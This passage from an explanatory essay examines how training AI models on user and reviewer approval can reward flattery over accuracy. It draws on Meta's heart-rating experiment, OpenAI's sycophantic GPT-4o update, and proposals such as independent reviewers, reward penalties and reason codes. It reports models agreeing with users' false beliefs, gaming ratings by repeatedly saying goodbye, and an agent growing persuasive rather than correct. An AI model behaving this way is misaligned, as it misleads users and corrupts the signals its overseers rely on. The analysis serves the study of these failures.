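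Planted faults may not reveal the change either, because reviewers may still catch 40% of them if the accountant writes the faulty drafts without the reassuring sentence. The shop needs to measure how often reviewers catch the trained agent's own mistakes. An accountant could check 400 randomly chosen accepted drafts against the receipts, ignoring the agent's explanation. On average, this would find about 12 faulty drafts if the work had improved and about 33 if the agent had only become more persuasive.

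The verdicts are still useful after training, because a rejection for a wrong price can lead a developer to a bug. But the acceptance rate is no longer an independent check on the agent, because the shop has trained the agent to raise it.

### Keeping an independent check

The most direct remedy is to keep some reviewers and records out of training, using reviewers who judge differently from the people whose feedback trained the model. Setting aside a random tenth of users' thumbs would show whether the model had only memorised its training examples, but a model that flatters users in general will also please the users in that tenth. Meta's A/B test counted new hearts from real users, which confirmed the gain but didn't show that the answers were better. OpenAI's expert testers were closer to an independent panel.

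Independent verdicts also lose value if a team uses them repeatedly to choose between versions. Suppose the shop trains 20 versions of its agent, all with a true error rate of 5%, and the accountant checks 400 drafts from each. On average, the best-scoring version will seem to have an error rate of about 3%, just by chance. The accountant should check that version again on new drafts before the shop relies on the figure.

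Giving experts' verdicts more weight should help where users can't judge an answer, but experts miss faults too, and the Meta model learned to say goodbye even though most of its reward came from models of experts' judgments. Automated judges are cheaper but can be biased in the same way. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude to write grading rules for values such as supportiveness, and some of the rules rewarded agreement, including one that favoured answers that "validate their views". The researchers then trained a small model on rules for 20 values they had picked as likely to cause this problem. It agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% when the rules favoured the opposite values.

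Of the possible remedies, Meta's experiment most directly tested limiting the weight of user ratings. At a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.3, the model lost about 5% of its helpfulness score instead of 16%, and it didn't say goodbye over and over. But "bye" still appeared almost three times as often as in the version without hearts, and the lower weight reduced the gain in hearts by about two thirds. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer also scores well on helpfulness, but they left this for future work.

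Shapira and colleagues propose a different limit, which subtracts a penalty from the reward when the model agrees with a false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing such agreement. In the simple case above, that penalty is one point, equal to the advantage that agreement had. They haven't tested this penalty, though they cite an earlier experiment in which a similar one reduced sycophancy. To use it, a developer would need a reliable way to tell when the user is wrong and the model agrees.

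Scoring later outcomes would give users time to discover mistakes, and OpenAI promised something similar when it said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Meta found that users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active a week or two later. But people may return to a chatbot because it flatters them. Sharma and colleagues found that some users immediately regretted sending personal messages written by Claude, but most users who had acted on false beliefs that Claude supported kept believing them. If asked again after a month, those who still held the false beliefs would probably give another thumbs-up. A shop can check a refund more reliably because it can compare the refund with the receipt, whatever the customer or reviewer thinks.

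### What a typed record would have added

A thumbs-up doesn't show whether the user found an answer correct, useful or merely pleasant. A reason code could separate these, and OpenAI could then have left "pleasant" out of the reward or given it less weight. If the codes had shown, for example, that approval rose by five points after the update almost entirely because of pleasantness, the A/B test would have looked much less reassuring.

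Other fields could have recorded whether memory was on and whether the user had stated an opinion before asking. With the second, analysts could have checked whether approval rose mainly when the model agreed. A user who changed their mind could have added a second record that pointed to the first, as the accountant did with the refund. In the booking experiment, a link to the trace would have let a reviewer see that the booking had failed, which the simulated user couldn't see.

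Reason codes would not have helped with users who believed a flattering answer, because they would have chosen "correct". If OpenAI had then used "correct" as a reward, it would have trained the model to give answers that users believe, whether or not they were accurate. Fewer people would also have answered a longer form, and those who did might not have been typical.

The expert testers might have benefited most from a form with a fixed list of reasons. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, so it could have included "too agreeable" on the list. If several testers had chosen that reason, the warning would have been clearer than a remark that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI would still have had to give that warning more weight than the favourable A/B test.
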